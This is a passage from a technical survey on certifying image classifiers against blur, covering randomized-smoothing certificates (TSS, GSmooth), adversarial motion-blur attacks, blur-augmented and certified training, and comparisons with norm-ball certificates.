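The paper's certificate is slightly more general: α < −ln(1 − p_A + p_B)/λ, where p_A is a lower bound on the winner's share and p_B an upper bound on the runner-up's. Setting p_B = 1 − p_A gives the formula above. When the other votes are spread over several classes, the general form allows more blur. With p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, the limit rises from 16.1 to 19.0. Li and colleagues derive the certificate from a broader theorem based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the best way to tell two probability distributions apart. Their notation is inconsistent. The theorem writes the distribution as Exp(1/λ), with the mean in the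 brackets, but the tables of settings put the rate there, so "Exp(1/10)" in the tables has a mean of 10.

Suppose a base network is right whenever the total variance is below some threshold T and wrong above it. Its share of correct votes on the sharp image is p = 1 − e^(−λT), and the formula gives a limit of T − (ln 2)/λ, which is T − 6.9 with a mean of 10. The vote does flip at this point, so no better limit is possible from p alone. The base network on its own would withstand blur up to T, so the voting classifier is less robust in this case. Its advantage is a guarantee that anyone can compute by counting votes.

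Other distributions of the random variance also give certificates. With a standard deviation of 10 and a share of 0.9, the limit is 16.1 for an exponential distribution, 16.1 for a folded Gaussian (a bell curve without its negative half) and 13.9 for a uniform one. At a share of 0.99, when the votes are nearly unanimous, the limits spread to 39.1, 31.5 and 17.0. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the exponential distribution gave the largest average certified range on all three datasets.

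### From sampled votes to a statistical certificate

Nobody can run the network at every possible variance, so the true share p must be estimated from a sample. Li and colleagues make 100,000 randomly blurred copies of each image, count the votes, and compute a lower bound on p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If 90,000 of the copies vote for the winner, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the limit on α falls from 16.1 to 15.8. With only 1,000 copies and the same proportion of votes, the limit would fall to about 13.

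Sampling also limits what a certificate can cover. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, p might be as low as 0.99993, so α can be at most about 89 when the mean is 10. If there were only 100 copies and they all agreed, the limit would be 20.

The result is therefore a statistical certificate, unlike a deterministic proof about a fixed kernel. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, so 500 certified images would include at most 0.5 false certificates on average.

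In return, the method treats the base network as a black box. It propagates no bounds through the layers, so the network's size affects only the time needed to run the network. On a single graphics processor, a certificate took an average of 7.9 seconds for MNIST, 30.9 for CIFAR-10 and 45.7 for 224×224-pixel crops from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

### What TSS certified

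Li and colleagues tested 500 images from each dataset. They trained the base networks on randomly blurred images and compared the voting classifiers with ordinary networks of the same design. In the table, "attacked" means that they searched the stated range for the most damaging blur for each image.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest variance α (width σ) | 36 (6) | 16 (4) | 36 (6) |
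| Ordinary network, sharp images | 98.6% | 88.6% | 74.4% |
| Ordinary network, attacked | 12.2% | 3.4% | 8.2% |
| Voting classifier, sharp images | 96.8% | 76.2% | 59.2% |
| Voting classifier, attacked | 91.2% | 65.8% | 52.6% |
| Voting classifier, certified | 90.6% | 63.6% | 51.6% |

Li and colleagues knew of no earlier certificates for Gaussian blur. A better proof could certify only another 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points of the images at most, because the attack fooled the classifier on the rest of the uncertified ones.

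The ranges are wide. The strongest filter in Brückner and Lomuscio's experiments, a 9×9 box blur, has a variance of 6.7 in each direction, equivalent to σ ≈ 2.6. On a 28×28 digit, a blur with σ = 6 spreads each stroke over most of the image, and a person might well be unable to read it. The same σ is much milder on a 224-pixel photograph.

The method lowers accuracy on sharp images by 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet. Li and colleagues write that they saw no apparent loss of this kind for transformations such as Gaussian blur, but their own figures contradict this. Some loss is expected, because the voting classifier rarely gives its base network a sharp image. With a mean variance of 10, only about one copy in ten has a σ below 1.

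The loss also depends on how strong the random blurs are. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues tried three settings, using the same distribution for training and voting in each. The last column below follows from the formula for α = 36.

| Mean variance | Correct on sharp images | Certified up to α = 36 | Share of votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.4% | 0.0% | 99.96% |
| 10 | 59.2% | 51.6% | 98.6% |
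| 20 | 53.2% | 48.4% | 91.7% |

With a mean of 5, fewer than 40 of the 100,000 votes are allowed to go to other classes. The base network was also trained on few strongly blurred images, since only about one in 1,300 would have had a blur variance above 36. With a mean of 20, the vote can be much less one-sided, but the typical copy is so blurred that the classifier makes more mistakes.

The theory also covers Gaussian blur combined with image shifts and changes in brightness and contrast, because the combined transformation still composes in the way it requires. TSS certified 32.8% of the ImageNet images against blur with variance up to 10, shifts up to 10 pixels, and brightness and contrast changes up to 20%.

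All these certificates apply only to the voting classifier, not to the base network, which might fail at a narrow range of widths that contributes too few votes to change the result. A manufacturer who wants the guarantee therefore has to install the voting classifier in the camera and run the network many times for every picture.

### Photographs that are already blurred

A TSS certificate starts from the sharp image and covers all blurred versions of it. This suits a test set, where the sharp images are available, but a camera in use has only the blurred photograph. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) distinguishes a robustness score from a test set, which indicates what to expect on similar images, from an individual guarantee, which applies to a new image whose original is unavailable.

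A certificate against Gaussian blur covers only blurrier versions of the image it is computed from. If that image is already blurred, the certificate does not cover the sharp original, because recovering it would require a blur with negative variance. For pixel noise, it hardly matters whether the certificate is computed from the original or the noisy image, because the distance between them is the same in both directions.

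Something can still be proved in the other direction. If the lens added a variance of α, the random variance ε on the original would exceed α with probability e^(−λα). In those cases the excess over α again follows the same exponential distribution, so this part of the vote on the original looks just like the vote on the photograph. If the winning class has a share of p′ on the photograph, its share on the original is at least p′e^(−λα), which is a majority as long as

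α < ln(2p′) / λ

With p′ = 0.9 and a mean of 10, this guarantees that the sharp original would have received the same label if the lens blur had a variance below 5.9. A unanimous vote raises the limit only to 6.9, or σ = 2.6. For a sharp image with p = 0.9, the limit was 16.1.

### Where variances stop adding up

The proof that variances add assumes an infinite Gaussian kernel and a continuous image, but software uses a finite kernel on a grid of pixels. A kernel of three pixels in a row with σ = 1 has weights 0.274, 0.452 and 0.274. Applying it twice gives the five weights 0.075, 0.248, 0.354, 0.248 and 0.075, which no three-pixel kernel can reproduce, whatever its σ. The error is much smaller with wider kernels. But when the mean variance is 10, one random blur in a thousand has a σ above 8.3, and a kernel that reaches 3σ to each side would have to be about 50 pixels across, wider than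 an MNIST or CIFAR-10 image.

Borders cause a larger error if the software pads with zeros. On a large all-white image, one strong blur reduces the brightness of the border pixels to about 1/2 of its original value. Two blurs of half the variance each, with the image padded with zeros again before the second, reduce it to about 3/8. Mirroring the image at its borders avoids this error because the mirrored image and the kernel are both symmetric. A camera adds another error when it rounds the blurred image to 256 brightness levels before classification.

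These errors may be far too small to change a vote, but the theorem as stated does not allow for them. Fischer and colleagues worked out how to include such errors for rotations, where the problem is more obvious: rotating an image twice by 15° gives slightly different pixels from rotating it once by 30°, because each rotation has to interpolate between pixels. Their remedy has three steps:

1. Find a number E such that the two-step result and the one-step result differ by at most E in ℓ2 distance.
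2. Wrap the base network in a second vote, over copies with random pixel noise, so that a difference of up to E cannot change its answer.
3. If the limit E holds only with probability 1 − ρ, subtract ρ from the winner's share and add it to the runner-up's before computing the certificate.

The same remedy could apply to blur. In the example with p = 0.9 and a mean of 10, a ρ of 0.01 would lower the limit from 16.1 to 15.1. The second vote takes more computation because each random blur needs its own set of noisy copies.

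### Blurs that do not compose

For most other blurs, applying two in a row doesn't produce a wider blur of the same kind, even without rounding. Two three-pixel motion blurs in a row give the weights 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9. Their variances add, as they do for any two averaging filters, but the weights are no longer equal, so the result isn't a motion blur of any length. Box blur has the same problem. So does zoom blur, the radial streaking that appears when a lens zooms during the exposure, which averages copies of the image at a range of magnifications. A second zoom blur gives the magnifications in the middle of the range more weight than those at the ends.

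Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, handle such blurs by training a second neural network to imitate them. This surrogate takes the image x and the blur's parameter θ, and has the form

H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x))

where F₁ encodes the parameter, F₂ encodes the image, and H turns the sum of the two codes into a blurred image. Refaeli and colleagues also had a network stand in for a nonlinear blur, but their verifier had to analyse it together with the wildfire detector, while GSmooth uses its surrogate to calculate how far a vote can shift.

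The voting classifier in GSmooth applies two kinds of randomness. One is a random blur parameter, with standard deviation σ₁, as in TSS. The other is random noise with standard deviation σ₂, which the classifier adds to the code inside the surrogate. The second kind makes up for the part of the blur that does not compose. When F₁ is linear, with matrix A₁, and both kinds of noise are Gaussian, the certified range is

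R = (Ψ(p_A) − Ψ(p_B)) / (2M), with M = max √( 1/σ₁² + d²/σ₂² )

The function Ψ converts a share of votes into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The quantity d measures the mismatch between the rate at which the code of the already blurred image changes with its blur parameter and the rate given by A₁. For a blur that composes perfectly, d is 0 and the formula becomes the usual one for Gaussian noise, R = σ₁(Ψ(p_A) − Ψ(p_B))/2. If d/σ₂ equals 1/σ₁, the range shrinks by a factor of √2. More noise inside the surrogate reduces this shrinkage but makes the images harder to classify.

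This is a proof only if M and the limit on the surrogate's error are both correct. M is a maximum over all blur parameters in the range, so if an optimiser misses the true maximum, the certified range comes out too large. Because the surrogate only approximates the real blur, Hao and colleagues also correct their results for its error. They prove that an error of at most e in the surrogate's output leaves at least 1 − Ce times the original range, for a constant C that does not depend on the classifier. But the error limit e must hold over the whole range of the blur, which is hard to establish for a trained network by sampling.

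The next table shows the certified accuracy for three blurs that none of the earlier methods in the paper's comparison could certify. The limits are in the paper's units, which vary by blur.

| Blur | Largest parameter | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom | 0.5 | 93.9% | 44.6% | 14.2% |
| Rotational | 10 | 95.9% | 39.7% | 27.2% |
| Defocus | 5 | 89.2% | 25.0% | 13.1% |

On Gaussian blur, GSmooth did about as well as TSS, with certified accuracy of 91.0% against 90.6% on MNIST and 67.4% against 63.6% on CIFAR-10. Its lower figures for the other blurs on CIFAR-10 are mostly due to the classifier's errors, not a loose proof. Under an attack with defocus blur, the voting classifier was right on 25.5% of the images and the certified figure was 25.0%, so a tighter proof could have added at most 0.5 points. An ordinary network was right on 16.6%. The gap was somewhat larger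 for rotational blur, with 45.0% under attack and 39.7% certified.

The certified results for TSS and GSmooth do not include motion blur. Hao and colleagues measured uncertified accuracy on the motion-blurred images in CIFAR-10-C, a standard set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images. GSmooth classified 70.5% of them correctly and TSS 70.2%, compared with 68.6% for AugMix, a training method that mixes several altered versions of each image and provides no certificate.

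## Searching for damaging blurs and training against them

A standard test set such as CIFAR-10-C contains only the motion blurs that its makers chose. A network can do well on those and still fail when the camera moves in another direction or slows down halfway through the exposure. In *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) searched for such failures with an attack that adjusts the blur step by step to push the network towards a wrong answer, much as a gradient attack adjusts pixels within an ℓ∞ ball.

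### How the search works

The simplest version gives every pixel its own kernel. If K_p is the kernel at pixel p, the new value of that pixel is

x(p) = Σ_q I(p + q) · K_p(q)

The attack tries to increase the loss J, a number that grows as the network becomes less confident in the correct class. Let g(p) be the derivative of J with respect to pixel p, which software gets from one backward pass through the network. No other pixel depends on K_p, so

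∂J/∂K_p(q) = g(p) · I(p + q)

The weights must sum to 1, so the attack can only move weight from one neighbour to another. The attack moves weight to the brighter neighbours if brightening pixel p raises the loss, and to the darker ones if darkening p raises it.

Guo and colleagues allow each kernel at most 15 nonzero weights and require the pixel itself to keep the largest weight. The second limit makes the attack weaker than the neighbourhood box would allow. For example, a pixel might have value 0.3 and three brightest neighbours of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, with nothing else in the window above 0.4. The box allows values up to 0.9 for this pixel, but the attack can raise it only to 0.675, by giving the pixel and those three neighbours a quarter of the weight each.

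Even so, this version fooled Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier from 2015, on 89.2% of the images from a 2017 contest on adversarial attacks. The altered images look more like noise than blur, though, because adjacent pixels can have very different kernels.

The main version is more realistic. It treats the picture as an object moving in front of a background:

1. A separate program, PoolNet, finds the most prominent object and cuts it out from the background.
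2. The search starts with the identity kernel and no movement.
3. It shifts the object and the background along two straight lines, makes a series of copies along the way, and adds the copies up with the kernel's weights. All pixels of the object share one kernel, and all pixels of the background share another.
4. It computes the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights and the two movements, and changes them a little in the direction that raises the loss.
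5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the network gives a wrong label or ten rounds have passed.

The object and the background may each move by up to 40% of the image's width and height. With these limits, the attack succeeded on 65.6% of the images. Looser limits raised the success rate to 94.8% but made the images visibly worse. Sharing a kernel makes the attack harder because the derivative for each weight is a sum over all pixels in the region, and a change that helps the attack at one pixel can hurt it at another.

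### Which certificates would cover these blurs

Guo and colleagues also tried several restricted versions, which help to show what a single-kernel certificate leaves out.

| Blur | Fooled Inception-v3 | Type of set that contains it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, object and background move separately | 36.4% | No single-kernel set |
| Tuned weights, whole image moves together | 62.4% | All averaging filters of sufficient size |
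| Tuned weights, object and background move separately | 65.6% | No single-kernel set |
| Separate kernel at every pixel | 89.2% | Neighbourhood box of sufficient size |

Letting the object and the background move separately adds only about three points to the success rate, while tuning the weights adds almost 30. For this attack, the assumption of steady movement therefore matters more than the assumption of one kernel for the whole image. A one-filter certificate makes both assumptions, so it would miss nearly all of these blurs. A proof over all averaging filters would cover the second row, but only with a very large kernel. For Inception-v3's 299-pixel-wide images, 40% of the width is about 120 pixels, compared with nine in the one-filter experiments.

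When the object and background move separately, the blurred image can fall outside the neighbourhood box, because the printed formula shifts the two cut-out pieces independently and adds them. In a uniformly grey picture of value 0.6, an object that moves one pixel to the right leaves a gap of value 0 on its left and overlaps the background on its right, where the values add up to 1.2. The box for this picture allows only 0.6.

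The weights of a real exposure can't be controlled, so for a physical test Guo and colleagues made them equal and moved the whole camera. They used 70 cars in AirSim, a driving and flight simulator. For each car, they used the search to find a direction and distance, moved the camera along that path, and averaged the pictures it took. The averaged pictures fooled Inception-v3 in 85.3% of cases but three other networks in only 10% to 15%, so the harmful movement was mostly specific to one network. A single trial with a mobile phone and a cup also produced a misclassified photograph. These camera blurs are close to what a one-filter certificate covers, except that a moving camera shifts near objects further across the picture than distant ones.

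The search was most successful with movements at about 45°. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the limit they set, which applies to the horizontal and vertical shifts separately and so allows a diagonal movement to be 1.4 times as long as a horizontal or vertical one.

Training against pixel noise didn't help against these blurs. Blurs made for Inception-v3 fooled three ordinary networks on 30% to 34% of the images. The rate was 41% to 49% for three networks trained to resist noise attacks. The noise training may not have caused the difference, because two of those three networks have the same design as Inception-v3, and attacks usually transfer more easily between similar networks.

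### How much accuracy blur costs

Ordinary blur also lowers a network's accuracy, even when no attack has searched for the worst case. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, measured this effect on VGG-16, a widely used network of the time. They resized ImageNet photographs so that the shorter side was 384 pixels, blurred them, and shrank them to 256 pixels for the network. They used top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

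Vasiljevic and colleagues found that VGG-16 scored 90.9% on sharp photographs and 83.3% after a horizontal motion blur eight pixels long. Defocus, which they modelled as an average over a disc, lowered the score to 81.5% at a radius of four pixels and 61.0% at eight. Simulated camera shake, made from random curved paths of uneven brightness in a 17×17 kernel, lowered it to 69.0%. The network also became less certain as the blur increased. The average entropy of its predictions, which is higher when the probability is spread over more classes, rose from 1.2 for sharp images to 3.8 for the stronger defocus. They suggest that a system could treat high entropy as a warning and ask for another picture, though this would miss any image on which the network was confidently wrong.

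They then trained VGG-16 for three more passes over the data, with blurred images included. The table gives top-5 accuracy in per cent, and the column headings show which images were used for training. "Mixed defocus" means defocus blurs with radii of two, four, six and eight pixels.

| Test images | Original network | Sharp and defocus 8 | Only defocus 8 | Sharp and mixed defocus | Sharp and camera shake |
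|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9 | 91.0 | 16.1 | 90.6 | 90.6 |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 61.0 | 87.9 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 82.4 |
| Camera shake | 69.0 | 79.6 | 60.5 | 80.8 | 88.8 |
| Horizontal motion, 8 pixels | 83.3 | 80.6 | 28.0 | 80.7 | 88.5 |

Mixed defocus training recovered 26 of the 30 points of accuracy lost to the strongest defocus, and accuracy on sharp images hardly changed. Most of the original loss must therefore have come from the lack of blurred training images, since a network can't recover information that the blur has destroyed. But the benefit depends on which blurs are used in training. Defocus training made the network slightly worse on horizontal motion blur, while camera-shake training helped with every blur in the table, probably because its random paths run in many directions. A network trained only on strongly defocused images lost the ability to classify sharp ones.

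Blur can also be removed before classification, but Vasiljevic and colleagues found that running a deblurring program before the original network worked less well than continued training, even when the program was given the kernel. Guo and colleagues tried DeblurGANv2, a neural network that sharpens blurred photographs, and it reduced their attack's success rate from 65.3% to 31.4%. Retraining the deblurrer on images from the attack lowered the rate further, to 22.9%, but raised the success rate of plain, equal-weight motion blur from 15.2% to 26.4%.

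ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019, made such tests routine. It contains the ImageNet validation images with 15 types of corruption at five strengths, and four of the types are blurs: defocus, motion, zoom and frosted glass. Guo and colleagues used its motion-blurred images to test whether their attack is useful for training. They trained one network on 1.1 million clean images and another on the same number plus 200,000 images from the attack. The first network had an error rate of 73.0% on motion blur, and the second had 53.2%. They didn't train a third network on 200,000 extra images with ordinary motion blur, which might have done as well, so the result doesn't show that searching for harmful blurs was necessary.

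### Results from 2026

*The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) reports the same pattern for convolutional networks tested on images with a Gaussian blur of σ = 2. Networks trained only on clean images classified about 20% correctly. When 10% to 20% of the training images were blurred, accuracy rose above 80%. Larger shares of strongly blurred training images reduced accuracy on clean ones, but training images with a blur of σ = 0.5 left it at about 92%.

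Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence, respond in a similar way. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) trained separate copies of a transformer, each on 10,000 ImageNet images with one of three levels of Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. Training on blur improved accuracy on new blurred images, and the strongest blur helped the most. Training on one type of corruption made almost no difference to accuracy on the other. Despite the word "adversarial" in its title, the paper fixed the blur levels beforehand rather than searching for harmful ones.

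Very large models still have this problem. A vision foundation model turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that other programs use for tasks such as classification. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six such models from OpenAI and Meta against nine kinds of common change, including JPEG compression and adjustments to brightness and contrast. They found that the models were generally not robust, and they propose further training to fix this without making the embeddings less useful. Their results are evidence about everyday image edits in general more than about blur.

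Tests also differ in when they apply the blur. *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026), a study of microscope images, distinguishes blurring the image before it is shrunk to 40×40 pixels, which imitates an out-of-focus lens, from blurring it afterwards, which is the more common test. A certificate can easily account for this difference because shrinking an image by averaging or interpolation is linear. The perturbation layer from the one-filter method can therefore output the shrunken blurred image directly, and the verifier still has only one variable to handle.

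### Why training on blurred images gives no proof

The accuracies above are averages over blurs that somebody chose or drew at random. An attack comes closer to the worst case but may stop short of it, as in the earlier example of the handwritten 8, where 10 runs of a gradient attack missed a counterexample. For any set of blurred images,

loss found by a search ≤ true worst loss ≤ loss computed from bounds

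Adversarial training trains a network on the output of an attack, which reduces the left-hand side. Certified training reduces the right-hand side, and a low enough value there proves that the network is robust. Interval bound propagation bounds the margins between scores, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) explains, and the training loss uses the lower bounds in place of the network's actual margins.

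The small network from the one-filter method shows how far apart the three quantities can be. Its margin depends on the contrast c across the blurred edge:

m = 0.6 − ReLU(c − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − c), where c = 1 − 2z/3

With two classes, the usual training loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). It is below ln 2, about 0.693, exactly when the margin is positive.

| | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search that starts at z = 1 | 0.433 | 0.500 |
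| True worst case, at z = 0 | 0.1 | 0.644 |
| Interval bound over all z from 0 to 1 | −0.067 | 0.727 |

The search gets stuck at z = 1 because reducing the blur slightly would lower the loss, but the true worst case in this toy example is the sharp image, at z = 0. Adversarial training with this search would lower the loss at z = 1 and might leave the smaller margin at z = 0 as it is. The interval bound overestimates the worst loss. It is above 0.693 although the network classifies the image correctly at every blur strength. Certified training would change the weights until the bound fell below that value. Splitting the range at z = 1/2 also lowers the bound, to 0.644, which equals the true worst loss.

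### The upper bound for blur

The same calculation applies to a whole image. At each pixel p, the perturbation layer adds z · (I ∗ A)(p) to the original value, where A is again the target kernel minus the identity kernel. When z runs from a to b, the interval for that pixel therefore has the width

(b − a) · |(I ∗ A)(p)|

The factor |(I ∗ A)(p)| is how much the full-strength filter changes the pixel. If the filter doesn't change a pixel, its interval has width 0. The width of every other interval is proportional to the length of the range of z.

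On the edge image with 3×3 box blur, the filter changes the two columns next to the edge by 1/3 and nothing else. The intervals are then:

| Set | Last dark column | First bright column | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood box | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Box blur, z from 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.333 | 0.667 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Box blur, z from 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.133 to 0.167 | 0.833 to 0.867 | 1/30 |

Cutting the range of z into ten equal pieces gives ten boxes of width 1/30. In each box, a pixel's value can differ from the middle of its interval by at most 1/60, or about four of the 256 brightness levels. This is between 2/255 and 8/255, the two radii common in work on ℓ∞ balls, and only the pixels in two columns vary. Existing programs for certified training could therefore handle each box with little modification.

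The boxes still contain images that no blur strength can produce, because interval arithmetic lets the pixels vary independently. Merging the perturbation layer with the network's first linear layer removes part of this error. Suppose a unit in the first layer adds a pixel from the last dark column to its neighbour in the first bright column. The blur raises the dark pixel by z/3 and lowers the bright one by z/3, so their sum is 1 at every strength. With separate pixel intervals over the full range of strengths, the computed sum ranges from 2/3 to 4/3. After merging, the unit's weight for z is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, so its interval has no width.

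To train on the whole range of strengths, a program can compute the loss for each of the ten pieces and minimise the largest. An interval pass takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes, so each training step takes about 20 times as much computation. Picking one piece at random for each image takes a tenth of the computation of using all ten, but it minimises the average loss over the pieces instead of the maximum, and a network with a low average can still fail on one of them. With either method, a verifier has to check all the pieces on the test images after training before anyone can claim a certificate.

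Narrower pieces give tighter bounds on a given network, but they do not correct its errors. If the network misclassifies the image at z = 0.7, the piece containing 0.7 will have a high loss however narrow it is, and that loss reflects a real error. In other pieces, the loss may come only from loose bounds. Training to reduce it then restricts the network without correcting any mistake, which is one reason certified training tends to lower accuracy on clean images.

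### Certified training for filters, frequencies and rotations

Brückner and Lomuscio studied certified training for filters in *Certified Training for Convolutional Perturbations* (2026), a workshop paper at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. They were motivated by the motion blur that a shaking camera causes while a system is running, which makes vision models hard to use in critical applications. Brückner writes in his profile at SAIL, the research group where both work, that he aims more broadly to make networks robust to more than noise while keeping their standard accuracy.

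*Robustness to Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Hanspal, De Palma and Lomuscio, 2025) developed verification and certified training for changes to the waves that make up an image, which range from broad variations in brightness to fine texture. A symmetric blur such as defocus only changes the waves' strengths, and usually weakens the fine ones most. But a set that lets every wave vary independently would be much larger than the set of blurs, just as the neighbourhood box is.

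Certified training is harder for rotation and scaling than for filters of variable strength. When an image rotates, a thin bright line can sweep across a pixel, taking it from dark to bright and back. The pixel's values at the two ends of the range of angles therefore don't bound its values in between. A verifier has to bound the interpolation between pixels over the whole range instead, and the verifiers that did this were too slow to run at every training step. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2023) made such training practical with a much faster verifier for graphics processors. For filters of variable strength, the values at the two ends of the range of strengths are each pixel's exact limits, and one convolution per training image and filter is enough to compute them.

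## Filter certificates and norm-bounded certificates compared

A certificate for an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 ball already covers some blur, because weakly blurred images lie inside the ball. Computing how much blur it covers takes only one convolution.

### How far a filter moves an image

The one-filter method moves the image along a straight line from the original x̄ to the fully filtered image y. If P is the target kernel and Id the identity kernel, then y − x̄ = I ∗ (P − Id). The distance between the original and the image at strength z is therefore

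‖x(z) − x̄‖ = z · ‖I ∗ (P − Id)‖

in any norm. A ball of radius ε contains the filtered image as long as z is at most ε / ‖I ∗ (P − Id)‖.

On the edge image, 3×3 box blur changes the pixels in two columns by 1/3 and leaves the rest unchanged, so the ℓ∞ distance is z/3. The ℓ2 distance also depends on how many pixels change. In a 32×32 grey image, 64 pixels change, so the ℓ2 distance is z · √64 / 3, or about 2.67z. The table shows the same calculation for other filters.

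| Filter on the 32×32 edge image | ℓ∞ distance | Covered by ε = 8/255 | ℓ2 distance | Covered by radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box blur, 3×3 | 0.33z | z up to 0.09 | 2.67z | z up to 0.19 |
| Box blur, 9×9 | 0.44z | z up to 0.07 | 4.87z | z up to 0.10 |
| Sharpen, 3×3 | 0.25z | z up to 0.13 | 2.00z | z up to 0.25 |
| Vertical motion blur, any size | 0 | every z | 0 | every z |

A colour version of the image has three times as many changing values, which multiplies the ℓ2 distance by √3 and lowers the limit for 3×3 box blur from 0.19 to 0.11. Larger images have longer edges, so the limit falls further, to 0.04 for a 224×224 colour image.

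Blur changes images without sharp edges less. Where brightness rises at a constant rate, as it might across a clear sky, a symmetric filter changes nothing because the brighter neighbours on one side offset the darker ones on the other. The worst case for box blur is a single white pixel on black, which a full 3×3 blur (z = 1) darkens by 8/9. A certificate for ε = 8/255 therefore covers 3×3 box blur up to z = 0.035 on any image.

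These strengths are small, but the norm ball covers small amounts of every filter at once, including filters that are hard to encode. For example, the 3×3 Gaussian kernel is hard to encode because it is not linear in its width σ, but on the edge image the ball with ε = 8/255 contains this blur for every σ up to about 0.38 pixels. The ball also contains slight blurs that vary across the image.

### Blur certificates and pixel noise

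In the other direction there is no such guarantee. Let a and b be two vertically adjacent pixels of the edge image, and let a network have the margin

m = 0.001 − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a)

All rows of the edge image are identical, and they stay identical under every averaging filter if the padding repeats the outermost pixels. So a equals b, the margin is 0.001, and the network is certified for averaging filters of every size. But raising a by one brightness level out of 256, about 0.004, lowers the margin to −0.003 and changes the label.

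Certifying against filters works because a filter set has few dimensions. The certificate doesn't cover changes to the image in any other direction, and an image with 3,072 pixel values has thousands of other directions. Duong and colleagues also found that real networks lost certificates when noise was added to blur.

### The same networks under noise and blur

The 2022 verification contest included ℓ∞ problems for three of the network sets that Brückner and Lomuscio later tested with filters. The next table combines the results that Müller and colleagues report for the contest winner, α,β-CROWN, with the blur results for 3×3 kernels and strengths up to 1.

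| Networks | Noise: verified | Noise: unsafe | Noise: undecided | Box blur: verified | Box blur: unsafe | Box blur: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mnist_fc | 66 | 18 | 6 | 44 | 1 | 0 |
| oval21 | 25 | 1 | 4 | 22 | 8 | 0 |
| sri_resnet_a | 20 | 12 | 40 | 54 | 18 | 0 |

It would be a mistake to read the "verified" columns as a contest between noise and blur, because the designers of the noise problems chose the radii in three different ways:

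- For mnist_fc, they used ε = 0.03 and ε = 0.05 on every image, which is why there are 90 noise problems and only 45 for blur.
- For oval21, they searched for the largest radius at which a standard attack fails and the smallest at which a simple bound fails. They then took a value two thirds of the way from the lower of these radii to the higher one, so that every problem would be hard.
- For sri_resnet_a, they searched for the smallest radius at which an attack succeeds, up to 0.005, and multiplied it by 0.7.

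Nobody tuned the blur strengths like this. With a larger radius or a wider kernel, the same networks would have looked much worse.

The "undecided" columns are more informative. On sri_resnet_a, the radius was at most 0.0035, less than one brightness level, and α,β-CROWN still left 40 of 72 problems undecided. Venus decided every blur problem on the same network, although blur at full strength can change a pixel by dozens of brightness levels. Venus had more time, 30 minutes per problem compared with five in the contest, but it is hardly the stronger tool, since it solved fewer problems than α,β-CROWN in experiments by Duong and colleagues.

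The more likely explanation is that input splitting works for the single input of a blur problem but not for the 784 or 3,072 inputs of a noise problem. The contest's benchmark on uneven brightness, which has 16 inputs, supports this. α,β-CROWN settled 70 problems on it even though its network has about 45,000 units, four times as many as sri_resnet_a.

The mnist_fc row is also evidence that trained networks can behave like the toy network above. The 18 unsafe noise problems involve at least nine of the 45 pairs of image and network, because each pair appears at two radii. Only one pair fails under 3×3 box blur. If both experiments used the same images, at least eight pairs have a certificate for this blur at every strength and a counterexample with noise of 0.05 or less. Brückner and Lomuscio took their problems from the contest, but the contest draws images at random, so the two sets of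 images may differ.

### Norm-ball certificates in 2026

Certificates for ℓ∞ balls usually need a network trained for the purpose. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) start with a "teacher" network trained on attack images. They then train a "student" of the same design to reproduce the teacher's class probabilities, even when the student's input is under attack, and to keep the loss from interval bound propagation low.

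The teacher's results show why the second goal is necessary. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, it classifies 73.55% of the sharp images correctly and 41.99% under a strong attack, but the verifier verified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The student has a certified accuracy of 35.84%, but its accuracy on sharp images is almost 20 points lower than the teacher's. Müller and colleagues describe a similar problem on CIFAR-100, where attack training alone produced networks that could not be verified.

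One-variable blur is far easier to certify. Brückner and Lomuscio's ResNet18 was trained without certified training, yet Venus still verified most of the images for 3×3 box blur.

For ℓ2 balls, the best-known method on large networks is randomised smoothing with Gaussian noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has a share p of the votes, the certified radius is σΨ(p), where Ψ again converts a share into standard deviations on the bell curve. Sampling limits this radius, so even if all 10,000 noisy copies agree, σ = 0.25 gives a radius of at most 0.80 at 99.9% confidence. More noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to classify.

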